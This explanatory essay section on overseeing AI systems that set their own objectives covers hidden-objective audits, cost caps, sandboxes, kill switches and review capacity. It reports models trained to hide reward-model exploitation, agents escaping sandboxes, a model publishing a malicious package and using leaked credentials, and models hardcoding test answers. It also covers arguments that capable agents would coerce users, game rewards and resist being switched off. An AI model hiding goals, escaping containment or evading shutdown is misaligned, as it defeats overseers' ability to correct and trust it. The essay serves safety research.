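Auditors also have to examine the agent, because it may learn to pursue something other than what its objective rewards. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of this kind of audit. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scored it, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed.

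Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. Some models flattered every user, and others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. In a behaviour especially relevant to self-generated objectives, a model asked for a reward function wrote in a weakness that would let an agent tamper with its own reward.

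The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening fragments of text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

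The results depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned to misbehave from documents describing the behaviour and had received a milder form of training against confessing. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had received a stronger form of that training. For this second group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

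Repeating the audit couldn't by itself make up for a 22% success rate, because the misses weren't random. Conversation reliably revealed flattery, which appears in ordinary responses, but rarely revealed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. In a real case, an auditor would also have ten guesses and no known answer to check them against.

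It is uncertain how well these rates would carry over to a model that had picked up an unwanted goal from a learned objective. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerges naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours transfer to natural ones.

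On the other hand, a model that acquired a bad goal by accident might not have been trained to hide it. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and did not flag either of the two harmless models. This is encouraging, though five models are too few to estimate a success rate. Auditing agents stronger than Haiku 4.5 might also find more.

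Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that their agent often had useful evidence but failed to see what it meant. Some of the models cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers to the tests. One tool turned up signs of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent could check a hypothesis fairly easily but struggled to think of the right one.

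A readable objective gives an auditor hypotheses to check. The minus sign in DERL's household formula penalised good steps late in a task, so an auditor who saw it would watch how the agent finishes its tasks. DiscoPOP's objective slopes the wrong way, which would lead an auditor to test whether the model prefers responses that people rejected. An auditor can't get such hypotheses from DiscoRL's weights and has to start from the agent's behaviour.

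Training data can also give auditors leads, as it did for the three successful teams. A self-generating system produces much of its own data, so developers have to save the tasks, scores and discarded objectives during training. If they keep only the final model, its auditors will lack that data, as the team that failed did. A complete record may be far too long for anyone to read, though, and some of it may be as meaningless to people as the images used to train Clune's digit classifier.

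## Which fixed outer limits still work when objectives change?

An auditor may discover what an objective rewards only after an agent has acted on it. Developers can also set limits on the whole process that are meant to hold whatever the objective turns out to be. Such a limit is an outer constraint if the system's own learning is not allowed to change it. A rule that the household robot must stay out of the nursery is an outer constraint if a locked door enforces it and the robot has no key.

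Four tests help decide how far to rely on a limit. The limit should apply to what the agent does or causes, whatever objective the agent is training on. Something outside the learning loop should measure whether the agent has kept to it. The system should be unable to edit the limit or the measurement. The measurement should still track the harm that people care about in situations nobody planned for. The nursery door does well on these tests until the family moves the cot to another room, where the robot can reach the baby without breaking the limit.

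| Limit | Holds whatever the objective? | Measured outside the loop? | Safe from editing? | Right measure in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External verifier | Only for the answers it checks | Yes | If it runs apart from the code it checks | For correctness, not for harm |
| Cap on expected cost | Yes | If someone else does the counting | If the outer loop can't reach it | Only for costs that someone counts |
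| Restricted exploration | Yes | Depends on who judges distance | If the system can't add to the safe list | Weak far from known behaviour |
| Complexity budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Measures size, not harm |
| Written rules | In intention | No, the agent interprets them | Often not | Broad, but easy to misapply |
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes | If people configure it correctly | Until the agent finds a new way out |
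| Stopping and rollback | Yes | Needs an outside alarm | If the controls are separate | Only for problems that someone notices |

### Verifiers

A verifier such as Absolute Zero's Python interpreter stops a model from marking its own wrong answers as correct. But it doesn't restrict what the model does with correct answers, and a program that encrypts a stranger's files can still produce the correct output. The models that Shao and colleagues tested came to refuse less often, even though Python checked their answers throughout.

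Absolute Zero's list of forbidden packages is closer to a real limit on actions, because it applies no matter how much reward a program would earn. But it blocks only the packages that someone thought to list. A verifier also needs protection from the code it runs, because a submitted program that shares its memory might change the recorded score instead of solving the problem.

### A cap on expected cost

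Constrained optimisation separates what training should increase from what it must keep low:

maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d

Here θ stands for the agent, C is its expected cost and d is the highest cost that the designers will accept. In the breakage example, J counts finished tasks and C counts breakages. The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the two in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

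L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ × [C(θ) − d], with λ ≥ 0

The number λ, called the multiplier, acts as a price for each breakage. Training changes the agent to raise L, and after each round a separate rule changes the price:

new λ = λ + α × [C(θ) − d], or 0 if that would be negative

The penalty rises when the agent breaks more than the limit allows and falls when it breaks less. The step size α controls how fast the penalty changes.

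Suppose the limit d is 0.3 breakages an evening, α is 0.1 and the penalty per breakage, λ, starts at 0. Training can again produce policy A, with ten tasks and three breakages, or policy B, with eight tasks and none. With no penalty at first, training produces A. A exceeds the limit by 2.7 breakages, so the penalty rises by 0.27 a round, to 0.27, 0.54 and then 0.81. B is better at any penalty above two-thirds, so training switches to B. The penalty then falls by 0.03 a round until A is better again. Training ends up repeating one round of A and nine of B, which averages exactly 0.3 breakages an evening.

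A cap has an important advantage over a fixed penalty if the objective keeps changing, because the penalty per breakage, λ, can adjust. With one point for each task and a fixed penalty of 1 for each breakage, B scores 8 and A scores 7. If the outer loop then doubles the points for tasks, A scores 17 and B scores 16, so the fixed penalty no longer prevents breakages. Under a cap, λ would rise past 4/3 and training would go back to B. This works only if the outer loop can't change C, d or the rule for λ.

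The cap applies to an average, which leaves two gaps. If developers happened to stop training in the one round out of ten that produces A, they would release a robot that breaks three things every evening, so they also need to test the final agent. A robot could also break nothing for 99 evenings and thirty things on the hundredth, and still average 0.3. If a harm must never happen, developers should block the action that causes it instead of capping the average.

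Most importantly, C includes only measured breakages. If a sensor detects one breakage in ten, A's measured total is 0.3 an evening, so the penalty stays at 0 and the robot breaks three things an evening while staying within the limit on C. Training may even favour breakages that the sensor misses. If the sensor is a microphone that detects only loud crashes, a robot could avoid the penalty by cracking plates quietly. Even a perfect count of broken crockery would miss other kinds of harm, such as the robot unplugging a freezer.

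### Staying close to what is known

Sheth and colleagues propose restricting an open-ended system to behaviour within some distance ε of behaviour that people already know to be safe. They list several existing techniques that could help. One is to try an untested action only if a pessimistic estimate of its risk is acceptable. Another, called shielding, uses a separate component to reject unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

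How much this restricts the system depends on whether the list of safe behaviours can grow. If ε is 1 and every accepted behaviour joins the list, after 20 steps the agent may be 20 away from anything people originally approved. If the list never grows, the agent can never go further than 1, and the search will soon run out of new behaviours. A compromise would be to add a behaviour only after someone outside the loop has tested it, though the search could then go no faster than the testing.

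The measure of distance can also be wrong. A robot arm that moves two centimetres from a safe path may hit a glass. Distance is even harder to measure in language, since "delete the backup" and "do not delete the backup" differ by only a word or two. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could rate novelty and risk, but the search might then find behaviour that the model wrongly rates as safe.

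They also propose complexity budgets, which limit how much can change from one output to the next. For example, an outer loop might be allowed to change only 50 lines of a reward function in each round. Changed lines are easy to count from outside, and limiting them helps reviewers keep up. If a reviewer can check 200 lines a day and the system changes 5,000, the reviewer falls another 24 days behind every day.

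But a budget limits only the size of a change, and small changes can be dangerous. Deleting the line that penalises breakages would use almost none of the 50-line allowance and would make the reward function simpler. People therefore still need to inspect changes, though a budget gives them time to do so.

### Rules that the agent has to remember

A written rule can cover situations that nobody listed. "Ask before you delete anything" applies to emails, photographs and file types that don't exist yet. Sheth and colleagues suggest giving open-ended systems such general principles, but accept that they won't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour.

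A limit written into an agent's instructions is weak because the agent has to remember it and decide when it applies. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw that was instructed to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed its contents and discarded the instruction. The agent then began deleting its user's emails, even though its task hadn't changed and nobody had attacked it. The user couldn't stop it remotely.

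The OpenClaw agent that added instructions to its own configuration file shows a different weakness, since it could edit the text meant to guide it. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw users can now install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking. They report both incidents second-hand, so the details are uncertain, but neither failure is surprising in an agent that stores its own rules.

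Better training can help agents retain instructions. IT Brief New Zealand reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had found its model retained instructions less reliably in long runs, and that working on the problem improved the model's alignment during extended tasks. For a rule about deleting emails, enforcement outside the agent would be more dependable. The email server could hold every deletion until the owner approved it, whether or not the agent retained the rule. This works for rules about specific actions, but a server can't enforce a rule such as "be honest".

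### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps an agent from reaching anything outside it. The network's configuration determines what gets through, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. A sandbox is therefore one of the most useful limits for a system whose objectives change, provided it really is closed.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to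 enter a security company's database.

Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The faulty isolation was also easy to overlook. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic identified those transcripts in August and only then found the fourth incident, from January.

The incidents also show how much a written rule depends on the agent's reading of the facts. Mythos 5 kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't, so a rule against attacking real companies might not have stopped it. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when Anthropic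 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Even monitoring can depend on an agent's actual or stated beliefs. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated what the model wrote about being in a simulation as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. A record of network traffic would depend less on the model's account of its situation.

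OpenAI had a similar failure during training. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on September 20 an agent used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. A leak is especially worrying during training because, if the chatbot's answers help the agent earn reward, training may strengthen the habit of looking for gaps.

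Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI then stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Communication between tasks matters for self-generated objectives even if nothing reaches the internet. If one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, a hidden channel could carry the answers, and the solver's success rate would no longer measure anything useful.

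Some systems are harder to train offline. DR Tulu learns to write reports by searching the web, so its developers would have to give it a stored copy of the web to train it offline. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. A model could stop refusing harmful requests or learn to flatter people inside the sandbox, and the damage would begin when its developers released it.

### Stopping and going back

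A developer can stop a run only after noticing that something is wrong. In OpenAI's September incident, an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out stricter controls. According to 日本時事新聞's report on these controls, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

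If someone had given that order as soon as staff acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Twelve of the 16 minutes passed before the alert, so OpenAI would now gain more from faster detection than from a faster halt.

Politicians want such controls to be compulsory. Stan describes a bill in the US Congress that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. California's governor has ordered officials to work towards a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with regular checks on whether it works. These checks matter because OpenAI expected its automatic stop to work too. Experts quoted in the coverage doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. This is a bigger problem for a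 released model than for a single training run.

Stopping a system also does little against gradual changes that set off no alarm, such as the OpenClaw agent's drift after it edited its configuration file.

After stopping a run, developers usually want to return to an earlier version. If the system generates its own objectives, they have to restore the reward function, the practice tasks, and any notes or instructions the system wrote for itself, as well as the agent. Suppose the outer loop removed a robot's breakage penalty last week, and the owner restores only the robot as it was yesterday, when it was still fairly careful. The reward function still has no breakage penalty, so further training will make the robot less careful again.

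*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment with planted tasks in which a system's successors inherited its instruction to skip a security check and still wrote insecure code after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The survey also warns that a system able to edit its audit or rollback procedures could weaken oversight of its later changes, and it notes that little evidence exists on repairing a system and then letting it resume learning.

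Rollback can't undo effects outside the system either. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company, and restoring an earlier version of the model would not have brought them back. Developers can rely on rollback much more when a sandbox has kept a mistake's effects inside the experiment.

### Speed, novelty and safety

All these limits seem to slow a system down or narrow what it can find. Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, which they call the "impossible triangle". Speed is how fast a system produces new outputs, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system respects constraints and avoids harm.

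Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry, or roughly one for every eleven add-ons. Without a slower or less inventive registry for comparison, these figures don't show that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities.

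The claim is also stronger than it needs to be. It may well be impossible to maximize all three at once, but improving two doesn't always worsen the third, because a badly designed system can improve in every respect. If Anthropic's testing partner had configured its network correctly, the tests would have been safer, and the models could have worked on the intended problems just as fast.

Sheth and colleagues' argument is more convincing if people have to review the outputs and their time is limited. With 40 hours of review a week, a system that produces 20 outputs gets two hours for each, but one that produces 40 gets only one, and more original outputs probably need more time. But hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools would ease that trade-off.

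Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. With the same chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that work. This supports a trade-off between safety and speed with present methods, but the figures don't measure any effect on novelty. The controls also didn't provide complete protection, since the agent that contacted a chatbot got out a month later.

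The triangle is still an assertion, though its weaker form is plausible. To test it, researchers could run the same open-ended search several times under stricter and looser limits. They would measure how many outputs it produced each day, how well an observer with a fixed method could predict them, and how often an independent inspection found a violation. If some limits reduced violations without affecting the number of outputs or their predictability, the strong claim would be false.

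### When should stronger limits begin?

Few developers would accept every limit for every experiment, so several proposals set thresholds for when limits apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, based its thresholds on capability. A model that reached the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development, even if OpenAI did not plan to release it. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so in effect every such run would meet the threshold.

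Capability thresholds are poorly suited to some dangers of self-generated objectives. Zhong's self-scoring model was far too small to reach the "Critical" threshold for any capability, yet its character changed unpredictably. A small model is unlikely to do much harm by itself, but a developer could use the same method on a larger one.

虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means "When AI starts to build itself", sets thresholds by how much of its own improvement a system controls:

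| Level | What the system does | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed target | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited access to resources, compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous auditing |
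| 5 | Improves itself in a complete loop | In principle, no development without supervision; international evaluation |

The essay also recommends having different systems carry out different stages, so that none controls the whole loop, and requiring human approval for major changes. DERL and DiscoRL probably belong at level 2, because people fixed their measures of success. If DERL could also rewrite its validation score, it would move beyond level 2 without becoming more capable.

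This suggests a simpler trigger for stronger safeguards than capability or share of the research. They could begin when a system gains permission to change its own measure of success, its logs or its stopping controls. An engineer can check permissions before training starts, whereas a test of capability or values can miss things. But the trigger would have to include indirect influence, such as DR Tulu's effect on the criteria another model writes for it.

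No proposal has general support yet. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, sees broad agreement in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that systems capable of improving themselves need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should be. One difficulty is distinguishing recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, a problem Jackson takes up for the institute in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

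Competition makes any threshold harder to keep. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are no clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes, and analyses the decision to begin self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A developer that stops at a threshold loses time to a rival that doesn't. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic has therefore asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. Coordination would require each laboratory to know what the others were doing. A developer can easily check which files its own system may edit, but a rival would have to send in an inspector.

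## Can people vet the objective that selects the other objectives?

Limits on what a system may do don't improve the objectives it trains on. To improve those objectives, people would have to get the meta-objective right, since it determines which rewards and tasks are kept. This looks like much less work than inspecting everything a system generates, because a system may produce thousands of objectives but judge them all by one standard. People could apply that standard themselves by rating the results, or train a model to apply it.

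### Letting users adjust the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose that users' ratings should shape the reward. They object that developers usually reward language models according to an expert's rating of an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather use grounded rewards, which are based on measured consequences. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply measurements too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report that it was tasty, which an expert rating the recipe can only predict.

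No single measurement would make an assistant do whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out a reward. In its simplest form, this could be a weighted sum of n signals:

r = φ₁s₁ + φ₂s₂ + … + φₙsₙ

For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals s might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the weights φ to raise that satisfaction. This is the two-level problem again, with the user's satisfaction as the meta-objective J. The agent can learn from the signals continuously while the user answers only an occasional question.

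If the network put nearly all the weight on steps, for example, the agent might plan a 20-kilometre walk every day. The user's knees would start to hurt, their satisfaction would fall, and the network would move some of the weight to sleep, without anyone having to foresee the sore knees. Similarly, a robot's owner who finds broken plates will be unhappy even if no one wrote a penalty for breakages.

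Silver and Sutton think this could even stop a machine that was making too many paperclips, because signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it. They admit that the approach can't guarantee perfect alignment and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

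In practice, ratings carry little information. If a user gives one rating a week, testing 100 weights one at a time would take almost two years. Pooling the ratings of many users would be much faster, but the reward would then suit an average user. Ratings also miss any harm that users haven't noticed.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but expects this approach to produce agents that are indifferent to whether people live or die. Much of the essay is about specification gaming, also called reward hacking. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Adding heart rate to the reward would prevent this, but a more capable agent could satisfy both signals by forcing the user to exercise. An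 AI Spanish tutor with a five-year goal could bribe or threaten the examiner.

The user's ratings have the same weakness. An agent can raise them by helping the user, but also by deceiving or coercing the user. Silver said in a podcast that a paperclip-making system that understood people's distress would change its behavior as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could drug people or interfere with how the signs are measured.

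Even a reward that no one can game may produce the wrong goals. An agent that plans ahead compares plans using its value function, which it learned from past rewards. The value function may be wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they judge it to be bad without trying it, even though it would be intensely rewarding. Some addicts also take medicine that blocks a drug's effects. This is sensible for the person, but an agent that did the same would disable the reward its programmer was relying on to steer it. Normally the reward corrects the value function after the agent acts, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward.

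Byrnes's central objection is that every reward the network can produce would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. With 100 signals, each possible reward is a point in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If Φ is the set of rewards the network can express and S is the set that a powerful agent could safely maximise, the outer loop can find a safe reward only if Φ and S overlap, and better feedback won't help if they don't.

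Silver and Sutton rely on people correcting the reward over time, and Byrnes thinks this will eventually fail too. Today, developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch it off and change something. An agent good enough at planning would treat the off switch as an obstacle and could behave well until nobody was able to use it.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that every reward in the space is dangerous. Byrnes shows how an agent could game several rewards and offers to do the same for any other that someone writes down, but this does not prove the claim. He also thinks that a suitable reward probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, but says that nobody knows what it is. He limits the argument to future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He counts the apparent kindness of today's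 language models as some evidence in their favour, because they learned it from human text.

### Objections from readers

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that ordinary feedback would correct most of Byrnes's examples. An agent that began to bully its user into exercising would get bad ratings long before it was strong enough to force good ones, so it would learn not to bully. Byrnes replied that a chess program also learns early on that losing its queen is bad, and still discovers positions where it should sacrifice the queen. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can lose its queen in millions of practice games and keep learning, whereas people would probably stop an agent after one failed attempt at coercion. But an agent with an accurate model of the world might not need practice. The same reader thought it more likely that the agent's value function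 would learn some complicated stand-in for the reward, which would fail in strange ways in unfamiliar situations. As a better example of specification gaming, the reader suggested an agent that produces work people wrongly believe is good, such as a convincing safety proposal that doesn't work.

Another reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might admit the plan is incomplete but argue that developers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreversible damage. This may be right if failures are visible early, but Byrnes worries that developers would train away the visible signs, think they had fixed the problem, and carry on.

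A more hopeful argument is that companies will have to solve reward hacking to make progress. If AI researchers kept writing papers that looked good but were wrong, their work would stall until someone designed rewards that were hard to game, and those rewards would also help with safety. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which the owner of a reward button asks an AI to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has been in the bank for a while and an investigation has found nothing wrong. Such an AI could be very profitable until it became able to seize the button, so its makers could succeed commercially without solving reward hacking.

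Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, because people can't reliably tell a correct argument in that field from a persuasive one. The reader thought checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it. They didn't settle the disagreement, which matters for any plan in which people judge the results.

Silver and Sutton's plan still seems a good way to correct mistakes, provided that users can recognise harm and the agent can't control their ratings. These conditions can fail even if the agent isn't very powerful. For example, a flattering assistant may get higher ratings than a frank one without coercing anyone. Byrnes is right that nothing in the plan protects the ratings, so developers would need to protect them by other means. It remains unknown whether every reward built from such signals is dangerous.

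### Models that judge for people

People can't rate millions of results, so developers often train a reward model to predict their ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give each answer a score. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It can score any number of new answers, but training can push an agent towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the scores are a poor guide to what people would choose. Byrnes notes that a language model trained hard to maximise a reward model's score, with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, may end up printing the same word over and over.

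OMNI uses a model to judge tasks instead of answers. It starts with learning progress, which is roughly the gap between an agent's recent success rate on a task and a slower-moving average of that rate. A large gap suggests the agent is learning the task, or forgetting it, so more practice would be useful. But an agent can make progress forever on trivial tasks, such as arranging the silverware in slightly different ways.

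Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a language model a list of what the agent could already do and asked which other tasks people would find interesting. They multiplied the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed the same learning progress, an agent choosing by progress alone would spend 86% of its practice on the boring ones, compared with about 0.6% using OMNI's weights.

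They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting larger amounts of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 also invented the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Environment | Success rate needed | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Random choice |
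|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 20% | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 20% | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | 60% | 13 | 2 | 0 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned more of the boring tasks too, although they rarely practised them. The language model's choices worked almost as well as a perfect filter the researchers built for comparison. However, the researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring, and most people would agree that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five. In the kitchen, the other two methods picked tasks at random and often got ones that were too hard, so OMNI's lead there comes partly from proposing easier tasks.

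*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a larger role. The model describes a new task and writes the code for a simulated world, including the reward. A second check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. An agent then trains on the task, and other code written by the model checks whether the agent succeeded. If the agent failed, the model can revise the world or the reward and try again. Both successes and failures go into an archive that the model draws on for later ideas.

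In one run with a small simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one. OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or the judgement of interest. But when 50 people judged whether agents had succeeded, they agreed with the model's code only 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would consider the archived result wrong for about 6 of the run's 22 tasks, and later tasks would build on those errors.

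Faldor and colleagues say the success code is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because agents don't train on it. This is true within one round of training, but over several rounds the model keeps rewriting the reward until an agent passes the success code, so the process selects for passing it. If the model misunderstood the task, the reward and the success code may also contain the same mistake.

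### Interesting is different from safe

The second check in OMNI-EPIC is whether a task is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. "Worthwhile" might exclude some harmful tasks, but the other qualities could easily favour them. People write far more about bank robberies than about washing up, so a model that has learned from text what interests people may well rate picking a lock as more interesting than cleaning a sink. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of what is interesting may not match human values.

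This hardly matters for a simulated robot that can only move, turn and jump, but it would matter more in the system Faldor and colleagues hope to build, which could write any code and install or modify other software.

Developers can add a check for harm. In *TAP* (2026), a project that trains models to carry out real-world tasks safely, Claude Opus reviewed generated tasks on nine criteria, including whether the content was benign. Rejected tasks got one rewrite and another review. Of 640 drafts for the test set, 377 passed the review and some technical checks. This shows that a model can apply a long list of criteria to hundreds of tasks, but the figures don't measure how many drafts were harmful, because a draft could also fail for a wrong number.

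However, checking tasks one at a time can miss the effects of training on them. Models trained on the coding problems in Absolute Zero refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, even though every problem could be harmless and pass such a check.

Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it. If they trained the task generator to score highly on the model, the model might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. They propose to keep updating it with new human judgements, which depends on how many judgements people can make.

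### How much can people review?

A hypothetical system changes its objectives 500 times a day, and 1% of the changes are harmful. A reviewer who never makes a mistake has time to check 20 of each day's changes, chosen at random.

Five harmful changes arise every day. Each has a 4% chance of being among the 20 reviewed, so on average the reviewer catches 0.2 a day, or one every five days, while 24 others get through. On roughly four days out of five the reviewer finds nothing wrong, which could easily give the developers a false sense of security.

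Random checks are better at measuring a problem than at stopping it. After 30 days the reviewer has seen 600 changes and found about six harmful ones, enough to estimate that between 0.4% and 2.2% of all changes are harmful. Finding one harmful change can also help prevent others. If the outer loop keeps removing breakage penalties because the meta-objective ignores breakages, one example may lead the reviewer to the cause, and correcting the meta-objective would prevent the rest.

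There are several ways developers could catch more of the harmful changes with the same 20 reviews. The table is based on the assumption that a model ranking the changes by risk would put 60% of the harmful ones in its top 20.

| Arrangement | Changes made each day | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 500 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Review of the 20 riskiest | 500 | 3 | 2 |
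| Slower change, random review | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Approval before use | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |

Ranking by risk catches fifteen times as many harmful changes as random review. But if the ranking model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the reviewer may never see an example of it. The reviewer could pick five of the 20 changes to review at random and the other 15 by risk. If those 15 included half of the harmful changes, the random checks would catch another harmful change only about every 39 days. They would still eventually reveal what the ranking model was missing.

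Slowing the system down reduces the number of harmful changes that get through because fewer arise, not because the reviewer catches more. The benefit disappears if the system makes the same changes in larger bundles. A bundle of 25 changes has a 22% chance of containing at least one harmful change, and the reviewer has 25 times as much to read.

Requiring approval before use is the only arrangement in the table that keeps out every harmful change, but it slows the system by 96%. If the system continued to propose 500 changes a day, the review queue would grow by 480 daily, and after a month it would take nearly two years to clear. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and one who missed a tenth of harmful changes would approve a harmful change about once every 50 days. That is still far less often than harmful changes would get through under the other arrangements.

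All of these figures assume that a change is harmful or harmless by itself and that a reviewer can tell which by reading it. Neither is true of a learned rule made of network weights. The meta-objective would be easier to review if it changed rarely, because people could spend weeks on it instead of minutes. They would still have to notice what it leaves out. For example, a reviewer could approve "count the finished chores" without realizing that it ignores broken plates.

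### Overseers that learn

Sheth and colleagues accept that people can't review everything and propose several layers of oversight. Monitors that need little compute would screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable monitors or people. In the example above, a monitor that flagged 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones would flag about 29 changes a day. The reviewer could check 20 of them and would catch about three harmful changes.

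A fixed monitor might get worse as the system produced kinds of change that were new to the monitor. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that keep learning alongside the system and might be open-ended themselves. They offer this as a direction for research and haven't tested it.

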